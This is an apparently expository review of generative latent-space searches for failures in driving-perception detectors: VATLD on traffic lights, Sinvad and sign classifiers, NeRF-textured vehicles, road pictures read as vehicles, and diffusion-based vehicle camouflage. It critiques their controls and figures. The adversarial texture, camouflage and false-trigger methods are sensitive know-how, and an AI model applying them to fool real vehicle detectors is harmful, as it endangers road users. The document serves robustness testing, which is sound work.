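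It's not obvious that 512 trials were necessary. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), one of the works that Gou and colleagues cite for the method, presents it as a way to use far fewer trials than changing one pixel at a time. With a code of 32 numbers that advantage disappears, since moving each number up and down takes only 64 trials. The random trials do average over a wide neighbourhood, which probably helps because the score drops straight to 0 when a box slips below the IoU threshold. (Bayesian optimisation, another output-only method, picks each new code from a statistical model of earlier scores.)

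The estimate is also noisy. A number that has no effect on the detector will still get a gradient of around 0.09 by chance. Over 500 steps, the number would drift by about 0.44, close to half a standard deviation. A property can therefore change in the final image even if it has no effect on the detector.

### 6,830 missed lights

The detector was an SSD built on a small MobileNet V1 network, and its AP on the test images was 0.478 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Gou and colleagues ran the search on the training lights. Before editing, the detector found 7,286 of them, or roughly two thirds of the crops. The search made it miss 6,830 of these, a success rate of 93.7%, and failed on the other 456. Later in the paper, the number of misses is 6,803, probably because two digits were swapped, since only 6,830 and 456 add up to 7,286. However, the later split into training and test halves also uses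 6,803.

The rate is high partly because the criterion is easy to meet. A light whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.49 counts as much as one whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.10. Like Shetty and colleagues, Gou and colleagues report no comparison with random edits, although their 512 random trials for each light provided the data for one.

The cap of two standard deviations is loose enough to turn a light into something quite different. If the codes follow a standard bell curve, two unrelated lights are typically about 8 standard deviations apart across the 32 numbers, while changing every number by the maximum allowed moves a light 11.3. A light that was already unusual can also end up far outside anything in the training data.

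A tester could instead pull codes towards the average one. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried this with a GAN. Without the pull, people accepted 11 of 25 generated test images of handwritten digits as valid. When every code moved 40% of the way to the average, they accepted 20. On small colour photographs, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17. These are small samples, and the accepted images also became more alike. Losing that variety would be a real drawback for traffic lights, since the dark and oddly coloured ones that a tester most wants to try are probably far from the average.

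### From a robustness score to a visible weakness

Gou and colleagues also record how far the search had to move each light before the detector missed it. They call this semantic robustness:

sr = ‖ε / std(Z)‖₁ / (λD)

Here ε is the change in the code, and std(Z) is the standard deviation of each dimension, meaning each number in the code. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the sizes of the changes. λ is the cap, and D is the number of dimensions. With 32 dimensions and a cap of 2, the largest possible total is 64. If the detector misses a light after 8 dimensions have moved by half a standard deviation each, the total is 4 and the score is 4/64, or 0.0625. A light that the detector never misses during the search scores 1, and the detector's overall score is the average over all lights.

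Moving two dimensions by two standard deviations each would also give 0.0625, so the score doesn't distinguish one or two drastic changes from many slight ones. Gou and colleagues intend the score to measure the smallest change that causes a failure, but it doesn't really do so, because their search follows one estimated direction and a better search might find a smaller change.

VATLD maps the traffic lights along the two directions in which their latent codes vary most. Green lights are on the left and red ones on the right, with dark lights at the bottom and bright ones at the top. Testers can colour the map by confidence or robustness score and select any area where the scores look bad. The software then ranks the latent dimensions by mutual information, which measures how well a dimension's value predicts whether a light is in the selected area.

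Bosch's testers saw that robustness was better for green lights than for red ones and very low at the bottom centre of the map, so they selected that patch. The top two dimensions were 7 and 4. The selected range held lights of ambiguous colour along dimension 7 and dark lights along dimension 4. The gradients along dimension 7 also pointed towards the ambiguous middle. The testers moved some lights along their gradients and watched the detector's response, then went back to the original scenes. Many of the lights with low robustness were far away, in the shadow of a building or tree, or partly hidden.

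This result is much more useful than a lower AP because an engineer can use it to decide which lights to collect. But mutual information only identifies what the selected lights have in common. Distant lights tend to be both dark and small in the photograph, and the code can't record size directly because every crop is 64×64, so darkness may be partly a proxy for distance. To separate the two, a tester could change dimension 4 alone on large, nearby lights.

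The search may also have added less than it seems. Dark and ambiguous lights already stood out when the testers coloured the map by the detector's confidence on unedited lights. If the detector finds a light with a confidence of 0.55, a small edit is enough to bring that below 0.5, so low confidence and low robustness will often go together. Comparing lights with the same starting confidence would show whether smaller edits make the detector miss dark ones. Other findings came entirely from unedited lights, such as the detector's poor performance on very bright red lights, which were more common in the test images than in the training images.

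Chen and colleagues get closer to isolating a cause by changing one control of a GAN at a time. They tested YOLOv8, a 2023 successor to YOLOv3, on generated cars. The controls that most affected its confidence included colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast. Because the GAN was trained only on cars, they assumed that every edited image still showed a car. Changing one control at a time was less effective at finding cases where the detector's output was about to change, and they suggest that only coarser changes may alter YOLOv8's output.

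Gou and colleagues developed VATLD over more than a year with four experts from a Bosch department that tests automated driving functions. They report that the department adopted it in its testing platform and used it on production data and detectors. Confidentiality kept those results out of the paper. On the public data, the experts found the help with targeting weak spots "specifically useful", but some displays, such as the gradient maps, overwhelmed them. They also wanted to track quality across datasets and models. It's good evidence that testers could work with such a tool, though two of the four had helped to build it and the paper gives no count of faults found in production. (Gou and colleagues also retrained the detector on the generated lights, with some improvement.)

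### Finding faults that someone planted

Nobody knows for certain why Bosch's detector struggled with dark traffic lights, so there is no way to check whether VATLD's explanation is complete. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the search finds it.

Much of this work has its software-testing origins in Sinvad, the test generator that Riccio and Tonella ran on house numbers. *SINVAD* (2020) introduced it for image classifiers, and *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) extended the experiments. Sinvad looks for an image near the border between two classes by running a genetic algorithm on the codes of a VAE. The algorithm makes many noisy copies of an image's code, decodes them and runs the classifier on each decoded image. Copies that keep the original class get the worst possible score, and the rest score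 better the closer they are to the starting code. The algorithm keeps the best copies, recombines and mutates them, and resets some of their numbers to the original values to keep the change small.

This search needs only the class the model predicts, not its confidence. The drawback is that the algorithm has no information about which direction to move in until at least one copy changes class. VATLD uses the confidence score, so it can rank a light that scores 0.7 as closer to failure than one that scores 0.9.

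Kang and colleagues planted faults in a classifier by mixing up training labels, for example between the digits 0 and 1, and counted how often Sinvad could turn an image of one class into something the classifier assigned to the other. On handwritten digits with up to 10% of the labels mixed up, this count had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for errors on the ordinary test set. Above 20%, the test errors were about as informative as the count. The search was therefore most useful when the fault was too small to show up clearly in the test score.

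Sinvad's images are often ambiguous to people as well. Kang and colleagues want this ambiguity because they are looking for the border between classes. Many of the images would be unusable in a driving test that depends on a fixed label.

The same problem affects Duan and colleagues' faster method, which replaces the repeated search with a single step. It moves an image's code up to halfway towards the code of a real image from another class. On VGG19, an old ImageNet classifier, this changed the prediction 6,137 times, compared with 942 for Sinvad on the same budget. But an image moved halfway to another class may no longer belong to its original class. Duan and colleagues check how similar the images are with another neural network, not with people, and they note that a changed prediction is not necessarily an error.

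In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich tested classifiers for German traffic signs with a planted fault that is easier to picture. Their search uses the classifier's gradients, so it is not an output-only method, but it gives the best evidence here on whether failures in a latent space can be traced to a visible cause.

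The generator is a conditional VAE. Its decoder takes the sign's class as a separate input, so the 16-number code can mainly represent properties that signs of all classes share, such as brightness and size. The search picks a class and a random code, then takes 20 PGD steps that may move each number by at most 0.5. It doesn't start from a photograph, and it uses the chosen class as the label. Giving the decoder the class makes the sign less likely to change class than with an ordinary VAE, but the method still assumes that the decoder draws a sign of the chosen class.

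Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 signs for each of 43 classes. A simple classifier got 76% of them wrong, compared with about 8% of signs from random codes. For a more accurate classifier, the figures were 44% and 2%. The simple classifier made the fewest errors on "no entry" signs, getting only 2.6% wrong, and it got almost every "bicycles crossing" sign wrong. Error rates tended to be higher for classes with few training images, though there were exceptions.

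Speth and colleagues planted the fault by training new versions of the classifier with wrong labels on signs that had a bright background. The brighter the edge of the image, the more likely the label was to be wrong. In one version, 10% of the training images met the brightness criterion. The team ran the search on this version, kept the signs for which it gave the correct class a low probability, and grouped them by their codes with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters.

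For the "no passing" sign, one cluster had 385 members, and the code at its centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings, so the method had recovered the planted fault in a form a person could see. The centre differed from the average code of bright-background signs by at most 0.41 in any dimension. The original classifier had three clusters, all more than 1.09 away by the same measure.

The search contributed less to this than the clusters might suggest. In another version, where 30% of the training images met the criterion, about 1,200 of 2,000 searched signs had the bright background, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 random ones. Speth and colleagues had also chosen brightness because they knew that the VAE represented it. As they point out, the search will not find a fault that the code cannot represent. They also tested classifiers on signs already cut out of the picture, an easier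 setting than testing a detector that has to find a small light in a street.

### Separating the edit from the blur

A latent search can show which visible property is associated with a detector's failure, but not whether a blurry 64-pixel reconstruction is a fair test. Redrawing alone may make detection worse, as it may have in Shetty and colleagues' test.

Kang and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier for ten kinds of object in 32×32 photographs. Passing the test images through a VAE, with no other change, lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 59.5% with a large, modern VAE and to 32.6% with a simple one. On handwritten digits, even VAEs with very small codes reproduced ordinary examples well but unusual ones less well. One odd-looking 7 came back as a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the VAE. This is a problem for testing rare looks, because the rarest objects are the most likely to be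 reconstructed wrongly.

Gou and colleagues don't report this check for VATLD, and their algorithm makes its absence more serious. The algorithm first tests the original light in the photograph, then a decoded light that has already moved one step in the latent space. If the VAE's blur alone makes the detector miss a light, the algorithm records a successful attack after one tiny step and a robustness score close to 0. Dark, ambiguous lights are probably the most vulnerable to this error because the detector's confidence in them starts low. Some of the weakness in that part of the map could therefore come from the VAE.

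It is hard to guess how much detail is lost. A distant light covers far fewer than 64×64 pixels in the photograph, so it may lose little when the decoded version is shrunk back into place. A nearby light has more detail to lose. Speth and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring about small decoders in general. When they decoded the average code for each of the 43 signs, the simple classifier recognised every one. But with random codes up to two standard deviations from the average, it failed on 33% before any search. VATLD's cap allows each number in the code to move up to two standard deviations from its starting value.

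Redrawing each light without edits, then searching only from the redrawn lights that the detector still finds, fixes this problem. Shetty and colleagues also left out this control. With it, the robustness score measures the effect of the edit rather than the reconstruction.

A tester can also check the diagnosis without a decoder, by editing the photograph directly. *TigAug* (2025) describes testing traffic-light detectors by shifting the light's colour tone in HSV, a colour format that separates hue, saturation and brightness. Like simulator settings, such edits only test weaknesses somebody has already thought of. But once a latent search has found that the detector misses dark, ambiguous lights, darkening the lights in the original photograph would show whether it still misses them when the image is sharp.

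## Learned three-dimensional objects placed in camera images

An edited photograph tests one appearance of an object from one angle. On the road, a car's camera captures the same object many times as the car approaches, and a failure in one or two frames may not matter because later software can filter it out as noise. To test the whole sequence, a tester needs a model that can render the object from any position and keep its colours consistent. A neural radiance field (NeRF) with a latent code can do this. The tester chooses a code, a place on the road and a heading, and the model renders the object accordingly.

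In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) used a vehicle of this kind to attack camera-based 3D detectors, which estimate each object's heading and its position and size in metres. The name Adv3D-NeRF distinguishes their method from an unrelated 2023 method, also called Adv3D, that Sarva and colleagues at the driving company Waabi developed to search over vehicle shapes.

Shetty and colleagues redrew an object already in the photograph and measured whether YOLOv3 still recognised it. Adv3D-NeRF adds a vehicle to the photograph and measures how much worse the detector becomes at finding all the labelled objects around it. Both tests search over an appearance code, but they therefore measure different weaknesses.

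### How Adv3D-NeRF draws and repaints its vehicle

The vehicle comes from Lift3D, an earlier generator by the same group. Lift3D uses an image GAN to draw a synthetic vehicle from several viewpoints and fits a NeRF to those pictures. Li, Lian and Chen split Lift3D's latent code into a shape code, z_shape, which sets the density at each point in space, and a texture code, z_tex, which sets the colour. The search changes only z_tex because a new shape would be hard to reproduce on a real car. With its shape fixed, the object also keeps the outline of an ordinary vehicle whatever colours it gets.

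To draw the vehicle, the software picks a 3D box at a random position and heading on the ground in front of the camera. For each pixel, it finds where the line of sight enters and leaves the box and samples points only in between. It then shifts, turns and scales these points into a standard cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, so the same network can draw the vehicle anywhere on the road.

The colour C of a pixel is a weighted sum over the sampled points:

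C = Σ T_k (1 − exp(−τ_k Δ_k)) c_k

Here c_k and τ_k are the colour and density at point k, and Δ_k is the distance to the next point. The bracketed term is the point's opacity, and T_k is the share of light that passes through the points in front of it. Suppose a line of sight has three points with opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, from nearest to farthest. The nearest point gets a weight of 0.1, the middle one gets 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the farthest gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.09. The weights add up to 0.91, so the pixel is 91% vehicle and 9% original photograph.

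The software pastes the result over the photograph, runs the detector and follows the loss back to the texture code. This is a white-box search, and its objective is:

minimise E_b E_x [ −log(1 − P( I(x, b, z_tex) )) ] over z_tex

I is the photograph x with the vehicle drawn in box b, and P is the detector's confidences in all its proposed boxes. The two E's are averages over positions and over scenes, which the software approximates with random batches. A box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss and one with a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.11, so the search focuses mostly on high-confidence boxes. Averaging over random positions, called expectation over transformation, favours textures that work from many angles over those that work very well from a single angle.

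The objective uses no labels and lowers the detector's confidence in every box, including any box around the added vehicle and any that was already wrong. The search produces one texture per detector, which Li, Lian and Chen then tested on scenes that the search had not used. Gou and colleagues' VATLD instead finds a separate code for each traffic light and scores the result in the same photograph it used for the search.

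Adv3D-NeRF can restrict which part of the vehicle's body the texture covers, but it doesn't otherwise limit the texture. It has no equivalent of VATLD's cap on the code or Shetty and colleagues' templates. Li, Lian and Chen acknowledge that people can easily spot the optimised textures and that the lighting on the vehicle doesn't match the scene.

### Results on six detectors

The experiment used nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. The search used the 700 training scenes, and the test used the 150 validation scenes. The texture covered the whole vehicle. All six detectors date from 2021 or 2022. The nuScenes mAP covers ten classes and matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU, so these figures are not comparable with those for YOLOv3.

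| Detector | Backbone | mAP, original images | mAP, optimised vehicle added | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | ResNet101 | 0.298 | 0.127 | 57 |
| PGD-Det | ResNet101 | 0.317 | 0.132 | 58 |
| DETR3D | ResNet101 | 0.347 | 0.134 | 61 |
| BEVDet | ResNet50 | 0.307 | 0.132 | 57 |
| BEVFormer-Tiny | ResNet50 | 0.252 | 0.122 | 52 |
| BEVFormer-Base | ResNet101 | 0.417 | 0.238 | 43 |

BEVDet and the two BEVFormer models combine the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above, before detecting objects. The other three models work more directly from the camera images. This distinction had little effect on the results.

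Li, Lian and Chen attribute BEVFormer-Base's better result to its deeper backbone, the network that extracts features from the image. BEVFormer-Base uses ResNet101, while BEVFormer-Tiny uses ResNet50. The other rows of the table don't support this explanation, because FCOS3D, PGD-Det and DETR3D also use ResNet101 and each lost a larger share of its mAP than BEVFormer-Tiny did.

### How much of the fall came from adding a vehicle

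Adv3D-NeRF, unlike the photograph studies of Shetty and Gou, has a control that separates the effect of the search from that of the rest of the procedure. Li, Lian and Chen added the same kind of vehicle with its ordinary texture, and BEVDet's mAP fell from 0.307 to 0.234. With the optimised texture, it fell to 0.132. The ordinary vehicle alone accounted for 0.073 of the total fall of 0.175, or about 42%. The optimised texture reduced mAP by 44% from the control's 0.234, compared with the total reduction of 57% from 0.307.

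An ordinary vehicle can lower the score in two ways. It covers other objects, which remain in the list of true boxes even if they are no longer visible. Li, Lian and Chen also didn't add the new vehicle to the labels, so if BEVDet correctly finds it, the scoring software counts that as a false detection.

They don't say how much each effect contributes, but we can put a rough limit on the effect of the extra boxes. If BEVDet labels the added vehicle as a car, the extra boxes can harm only one of the ten classes. Even if they reduced a car AP of 0.5 to zero, mAP would fall by just 0.05, less than the 0.073 fall in the control. Occlusion of other objects by the new vehicle probably accounts for much of the fall.

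The missing label also makes 42% an imperfect estimate. When enough of the optimised texture is visible, the detector tends to miss the added vehicle along with everything else, so the false detections of that vehicle disappear and the score rises slightly. This does not happen with the ordinary vehicle. The optimised texture may therefore harm the detection of real objects more than the gap between 0.234 and 0.132 suggests. Adding the vehicle to the labels, and removing from them every object it covers, would show whether it does.

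Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, similarly criticise Adv3D-NeRF for drawing two vehicles at random in each camera view, which severely lowers the baseline before any attack. Adv3D-NeRF also pastes each vehicle on top of the photograph, so a vehicle 14 metres away can cover a pedestrian 8 metres away. In their own test, they put an object about the size of a bollard next to each target vehicle and use a segmentation model to cut away whatever a nearer object should hide. They optimise the surface of a mesh directly, without a latent code, but their controls show how much of an effect like Adv3D-NeRF's remains when objects are placed more carefully.

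BEVDet's mAP was 0.309 on the original images, 0.275 with plain grey cylinders and 0.160 with optimised ones. The plain cylinders account for 22% of the total drop, about half the share in Adv3D-NeRF's control. For a BEVFormer model, the share was 11%. An added object's surface can therefore disturb the detection of its neighbours without covering them. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the number of objects, and the main test used 15. A single object at a random, unobstructed place lowered BEVDet's mAP from 0.300 to 0.243.

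Li, Xiang and colleagues conclude that detectors rely too much on which objects usually occur together. Their main evidence is that the patterns on some of the objects look like pedestrians or traffic cones. This evidence is weak, because an optimised surface could disrupt a network's features without looking like anything in particular.

### Body part, distance and transfer

Covering a whole car in a strange texture is a crude test, so Li, Lian and Chen also applied the texture to one part at a time. They retrained Lift3D to label each point with the part of the car it belongs to. The software computes the ordinary and optimised colours for every point and uses the optimised one only on the chosen part. BEVDet's mAP was 0.148 with the texture on the front, 0.149 on the side and 0.151 on the rear, compared with 0.132 for the whole vehicle. The control scored 0.234, so texturing any one of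 these parts caused more than 80% of the drop seen with the whole vehicle.

The three results are surprisingly close, given that the vehicles had random headings and a texture on the rear is invisible from the front. Having two vehicles per view makes it more likely that at least one shows the textured side, but that may not be enough to explain the similarity. In one of the paper's examples, the detector finds the added vehicle normally because little of the optimised texture faces the camera. The averages don't show how often that happens.

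To test position, Li, Lian and Chen divided an area 10 metres wide and between 10 and 15 metres ahead of the camera into 100 cells. They put one vehicle at a time in each cell and measured BEVDet's mAP, then did the same for 30 headings. mAP fell by more than 30% everywhere. It fell most when the vehicle was close or sideways on to the camera, and they suggest the effect is proportional to the area the vehicle takes up in the image. A vehicle at 10 metres covers about 2.25 times the area of one at 15 metres. But a vehicle that takes up more of the image also hides more of the scene, and without an ordinary vehicle in each cell for comparison, it's unclear how much of the pattern comes from the texture.

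The textures also transferred between detectors. BEVDet's mAP was between 0.140 and 0.148 with textures optimised on the other detectors, compared with 0.132 with its own. Since the control was 0.234, the transferred textures had at least 84% of the effect of BEVDet's own. The evidence is weaker for the other detectors because Li, Lian and Chen report no control for them. BEVFormer-Tiny lost only about 30% of its mAP with textures from FCOS3D or BEVDet, and an ordinary vehicle might have caused most of that loss.

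The paper describes DETR3D as the most resilient detector in this comparison and suggests that it picks up less of the texture because it samples fewer points from each image. DETR3D kept the highest mAP in most cases, but it also started with the highest. Textures from other detectors reduced its mAP by 39% to 51% of its starting value, compared with 30% to 46% for BEVFormer-Tiny. With its own texture, DETR3D lost a larger share than any other detector.

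Li, Xiang and colleagues found less transfer when they used the plain object as the baseline. An object optimised on BEVDet had a third of the effect on BEVFormer that BEVFormer's own object had. An object optimised on BEVFormer had 58% of the effect on BEVDet that BEVDet's own object had. A tester who can't get the gradients of a production detector could still find useful cases on a public model, but a failure to transfer would be little evidence that the production detector is safe.

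### Road images that detectors read as vehicles

Adv3D-NeRF searches for objects that a detector misses. A detector can also report an object that isn't there, which may make a car brake unnecessarily. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for this error with a GAN that generates flat pictures of road surface. Rendering software places each picture on the road in a nuScenes image with the correct perspective. Most people would still say there is no vehicle at that spot, so the true label is an empty road.

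The method has two stages. In the first, Wang, He and colleagues train the generator against two goals at once. A discriminator that has learned from more than 2,000 photographs of real road penalises pictures that don't look like road, and the detector's own loss rewards pictures that it reads as a vehicle. In the second stage, they freeze the generator and search over its noise vector n, which serves as the latent code:

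n_(i+1) = n_i − α ∇J

J is the detector's loss when the desired answer is a vehicle at that spot, and α is the step size. The search takes 30 steps per scene, and the vector must stay within a fixed distance of its starting point.

Six detectors were each tested with 2,000 attempts on validation images. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the picture's centre. The table gives the success rates in per cent. Swin-T is a small transformer backbone.

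| Detector and backbone | Road left as it was | Random picture | Photograph of a vehicle | Searched road picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 |

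The controls rule out nearby real vehicles as the cause and show that an arbitrary picture on the road rarely has the same effect. The comparison with a photograph of a vehicle shows that these detectors often mistake a flat picture for a solid object. For BEVDet4D with ResNet50, the search scored only 4 points higher than the photograph.

However, the success criterion is loose. Wang, He and colleagues count any box with a confidence above 0.1, and driving software might ignore many of those boxes. If the box must be within half a metre of the centre, the success rates for the searched pictures fall to between 8% and 29%.

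An ablation on BEVDet with ResNet50 measured the effect of the latent search. Pictures made from random noise vectors by the trained generator caused the detector to fail in 23.4% of attempts, and searching the same generator's latent space raised this to 62.6%. Wang, He and colleagues also searched a generator trained only to imitate roads, with no influence from the detector. The success rate was 26.7%, so even this generator could produce some pictures that caused failures.

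Keeping the pictures road-like made the search less effective. When Wang, He and colleagues trained the generator without the discriminator, success rates rose to between 70% and 87%, but the pictures looked unnatural and barely changed with the noise vector. A search over the raw pixels reached 83% to 93%. The difference is roughly how much the constraint lowers the success rate, a reduction that testers who want plausible failures can expect.

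These pictures transferred less well to other detectors than the Adv3D-NeRF textures. The second stage needs the tested detector's gradients, so Wang, He and colleagues used only the first stage and chose the ten best of 500 pictures on the source model. Pictures chosen on BEVDet with Swin-T succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on BEVDet4D with the same backbone and 10.5% on BEVDet4D with ResNet50. When pictures were transferred between BEVFormer and BEVDet, the rate fell as low as 2.4%, close to the rate for an unaltered road.

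### Searching the codes of Gaussian-splat objects

Newer work often replaces NeRFs with Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. Drawing the blobs is much faster than sampling points along every line of sight, as NeRFs do, and is still differentiable.

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a latent search of this kind. It uses TRELLIS, a diffusion model that generates 3D objects from text. One part of TRELLIS's latent code sets which cells of a 3D grid the object fills, and the other gives each filled cell a set of features, which a decoder turns into several blobs. The search changes only these features, so the coarse shape stays fixed, much as the shape code does in Adv3D-NeRF.

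The search runs while the model is still removing noise from the code. A half-denoised code doesn't describe a clear object, so the classifier's gradient is a poor guide. Hu, Wang and colleagues therefore take a few large denoising steps ahead to get a rough preview of the finished object. They render this preview from a random camera position, compute the classifier's loss on the image and use it to adjust the current code before the next ordinary step.

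Hu, Wang and colleagues tested the objects on ResNet50, an image classifier from 2015, using videos of each object rotating. Without any search, the classifier was right about only 21.5% of the generated objects, which reflects more on the generator than on the classifier. A search without the preview reduced the classifier's accuracy to 17.9%, and the full method reduced it to 2.8%. To allow for the low starting accuracy, they also generated a twin of each object without the search and counted a success only if the classifier got the twin right. The search succeeded for 92.2% of the objects whose twin the classifier got right.

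The failures also depended partly on the lighting. When Hu, Wang and colleagues loaded objects found by the search into the graphics program Blender and changed the light, the classifier's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%. They tested the same classifier whose gradients guided the search, on everyday ImageNet classes and without a street scene or a detector, so the experiment shows only that such a search is possible.

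Vehicle generators with latent codes suitable for this kind of testing already exist. *GenAssets* (2026) learns a latent code for each road user in real driving recordings, then trains a diffusion model to generate new codes. It warns that generators trained on synthetic data perform worse on real data, a concern that also applies to Lift3D's GAN images. *RECAST* (2026) adapts TRELLIS to vehicles and builds a complete vehicle from a single crop of a driving recording. Both are meant for simulation, but no one appears to have published a search of their codes for detector failures.

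Driving studies that use Gaussian splats mostly change the blobs directly. *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimises the blobs' shape and colour to attack camera-based detectors. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a traffic cone to nuScenes scenes and changes the colours of its blobs within a fixed limit. Neither method has a decoder to keep the result looking like an ordinary object, but the AdvMTO results are still useful for planning a latent search.

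Cui, Tan and colleagues score only whether the detector finds the added cone, which avoids the problem of the unlabelled vehicle in Adv3D-NeRF. BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone was 0.79 with its ordinary colours and 0.10 with the new ones. BEVFormer keeps a memory of earlier frames, and when those frames showed the ordinary colours and only the current frame showed the new ones, its confidence was 0.24. A test that changes a single frame can therefore underestimate the effect of a lasting change in an object's appearance.

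The effect did not hold at every position. One version of the cone was optimised at 6.5 metres and at headings up to 30 degrees to either side. BEVFormer's confidence in it was 0.07 at 6.5 metres facing straight ahead, but 0.60 at 10 metres and more than 0.5 at a heading of 45 degrees. An object that can be drawn from every angle may therefore cause a failure from only some of them, and where the failure holds depends heavily on the range of positions used in the search.

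Colour also matters less to some detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. BEVFusion combines cameras with LiDAR, and its confidence in the cone fell only from 0.44 to 0.37 when Cui, Tan and colleagues changed the colours. Moving the surface by up to 10 centimetres lowered it to 0.24, and doing both lowered it to 0.18. But changing the colours alone lowered the confidence of DeepInteraction, which also uses both sensors, from 0.54 to 0.03, so adding LiDAR doesn't guarantee protection. Testing a detector that uses only LiDAR requires a search over shape. *OBJVanish* (2025) describes a search for text prompts that make a 3D generator produce human figures such a detector misses.

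## Diffusion models that repaint vehicles and scenes

Hu, Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model to build separate 3D objects. A diffusion model can also repaint a vehicle or the street around it in an existing photograph. It adds noise to the photograph's latent code and then removes the noise. A tester can steer this process through the latent, the noise or the denoising network's weights. A search over the latent or the noise has to start again for every photograph. Retraining the weights is slow, but the retrained network can then repaint any number of photographs without a search.

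### Retraining the weights to disguise vehicles

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a ControlNet for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model from 2022. A ControlNet is an additional network that gives the image model a layout to follow. Theirs receives the vehicle's outline, its pattern of light and dark, and a reference area that the vehicle should resemble. One version uses the strip of pixels around the vehicle as the reference area. The other uses something common in that type of scene, such as grass in the countryside or water on a lake, so that one disguise can suit many places.

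The first stage of training uses a structure loss and a style loss, without the detector. The structure loss compares the lightness of the vehicle's pixels before and after the edit, which keeps the windows and wheels in place. The style loss passes the vehicle and the reference area through an image-recognition network and penalises differences between their average features.

The second stage adds a detection loss, which falls when the detector classifies the vehicle as background. The network could lower this loss by shifting the vehicle's colours, which would barely change the style loss, so a colour loss penalises departures from the colours the first-stage network produces.

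The detector needs a finished picture, but a diffusion model trains on noisy latents. Running all 30 denoising steps for every training example, and following the gradients back through them, would be slow and take a lot of memory. Fang and colleagues instead estimate the finished latent in one step. Write z for the clean latent, n for the noise, and a for a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise increases. The noisy latent is:

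z_noisy = √a · z + √(1 − a) · n

The network predicts the noise. Putting its prediction n̂ in place of n and solving for z gives the estimate:

ẑ = (z_noisy − √(1 − a) · n̂) / √a

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8, its noise is 0.5 and a is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network predicts a noise of 0.4, the estimate is (0.94 − 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.875, which is close to the true 0.8. The decoder turns the estimated latent into a picture. The software pastes the vehicle from that picture into the original photograph and runs the detector on the result. The gradients pass back through only one run of the denoising network.

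This shortcut is also why the detector can't be used until the second stage. Early in training, the estimate often shows something arbitrary where the vehicle should be. The detector finds no vehicle there, so the detection loss would reward the network for failing to draw one.

### How much of the fall came from restyling

The COCO test used 400 photographs. The table gives AP50 (AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5) in per cent. Faster R-CNN is a detector from 2015, and ViTDet is a transformer-based one from 2022.

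| Detector and reference area | Original photographs | Restyled without the detector | Restyled against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, surroundings | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, common scene element | 85.6 | 65.1 | 16.6 |
| ViTDet, surroundings | 91.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| ViTDet, common scene element | 91.4 | 72.1 | 12.5 |

The middle column shows the effect of the first stage alone, which accounts for 24% to 30% of the total fall. (The supplement swaps the two datasets' rows for the full method, so the last column comes from the main results.) This control is better than any in Shetty and colleagues' test, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the new style from any damage caused by redrawing the vehicle.

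The earlier methods used for comparison, AdvCAM and Diff-PGD, were designed to fool classifiers, so they are probably weak baselines here. They optimise each image separately, and after 1,000 steps per image they lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 to between 61.1 and 66.4. The first stage did about as well without using the detector. The abstract's "more than 38%" is the smallest lead over these two methods in AP50 points, across both datasets, not the fall from the original score.

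The choice of disguise mattered less than the training against the detector. When Fang and colleagues changed the scene elements, such as using trees instead of grass in the countryside, AP50 was 21.1 for Faster R-CNN and 20.2 for ViTDet. Some of the effect comes from fine detail, since a denoising filter raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 15.0 to 29.8 on vehicles that matched their surroundings, though this is still far below 67.2.

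The disguises also transferred well to other models. Vehicles restyled to fool Faster R-CNN lowered AP50 from 91.4 to 40.0 for ViTDet, from 88.3 to 30.2 for YOLOv5 and from 90.7 to 39.0 for YOLOv8. Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, became less accurate at detecting whether a picture contained a vehicle, falling from 87.5% to 31.8%. These networks may share a weakness, or the vehicles may have become hard to see.

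Neither COCO nor LINZ is a driving dataset. The vehicles in the COCO photographs include boats and aeroplanes, and LINZ contains aerial photographs of a district in New Zealand. On LINZ, AP50 fell from about 98 to between 11 and 28. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint. In a single photograph, a vehicle's lightness depends on its paint, the shape of its bodywork and the sun, so a convincing edit doesn't correspond to a known paint colour. Matching a vehicle to its surroundings also works less well at ground level than from the air, because the pixels next to a car's outline may show a building far behind it.

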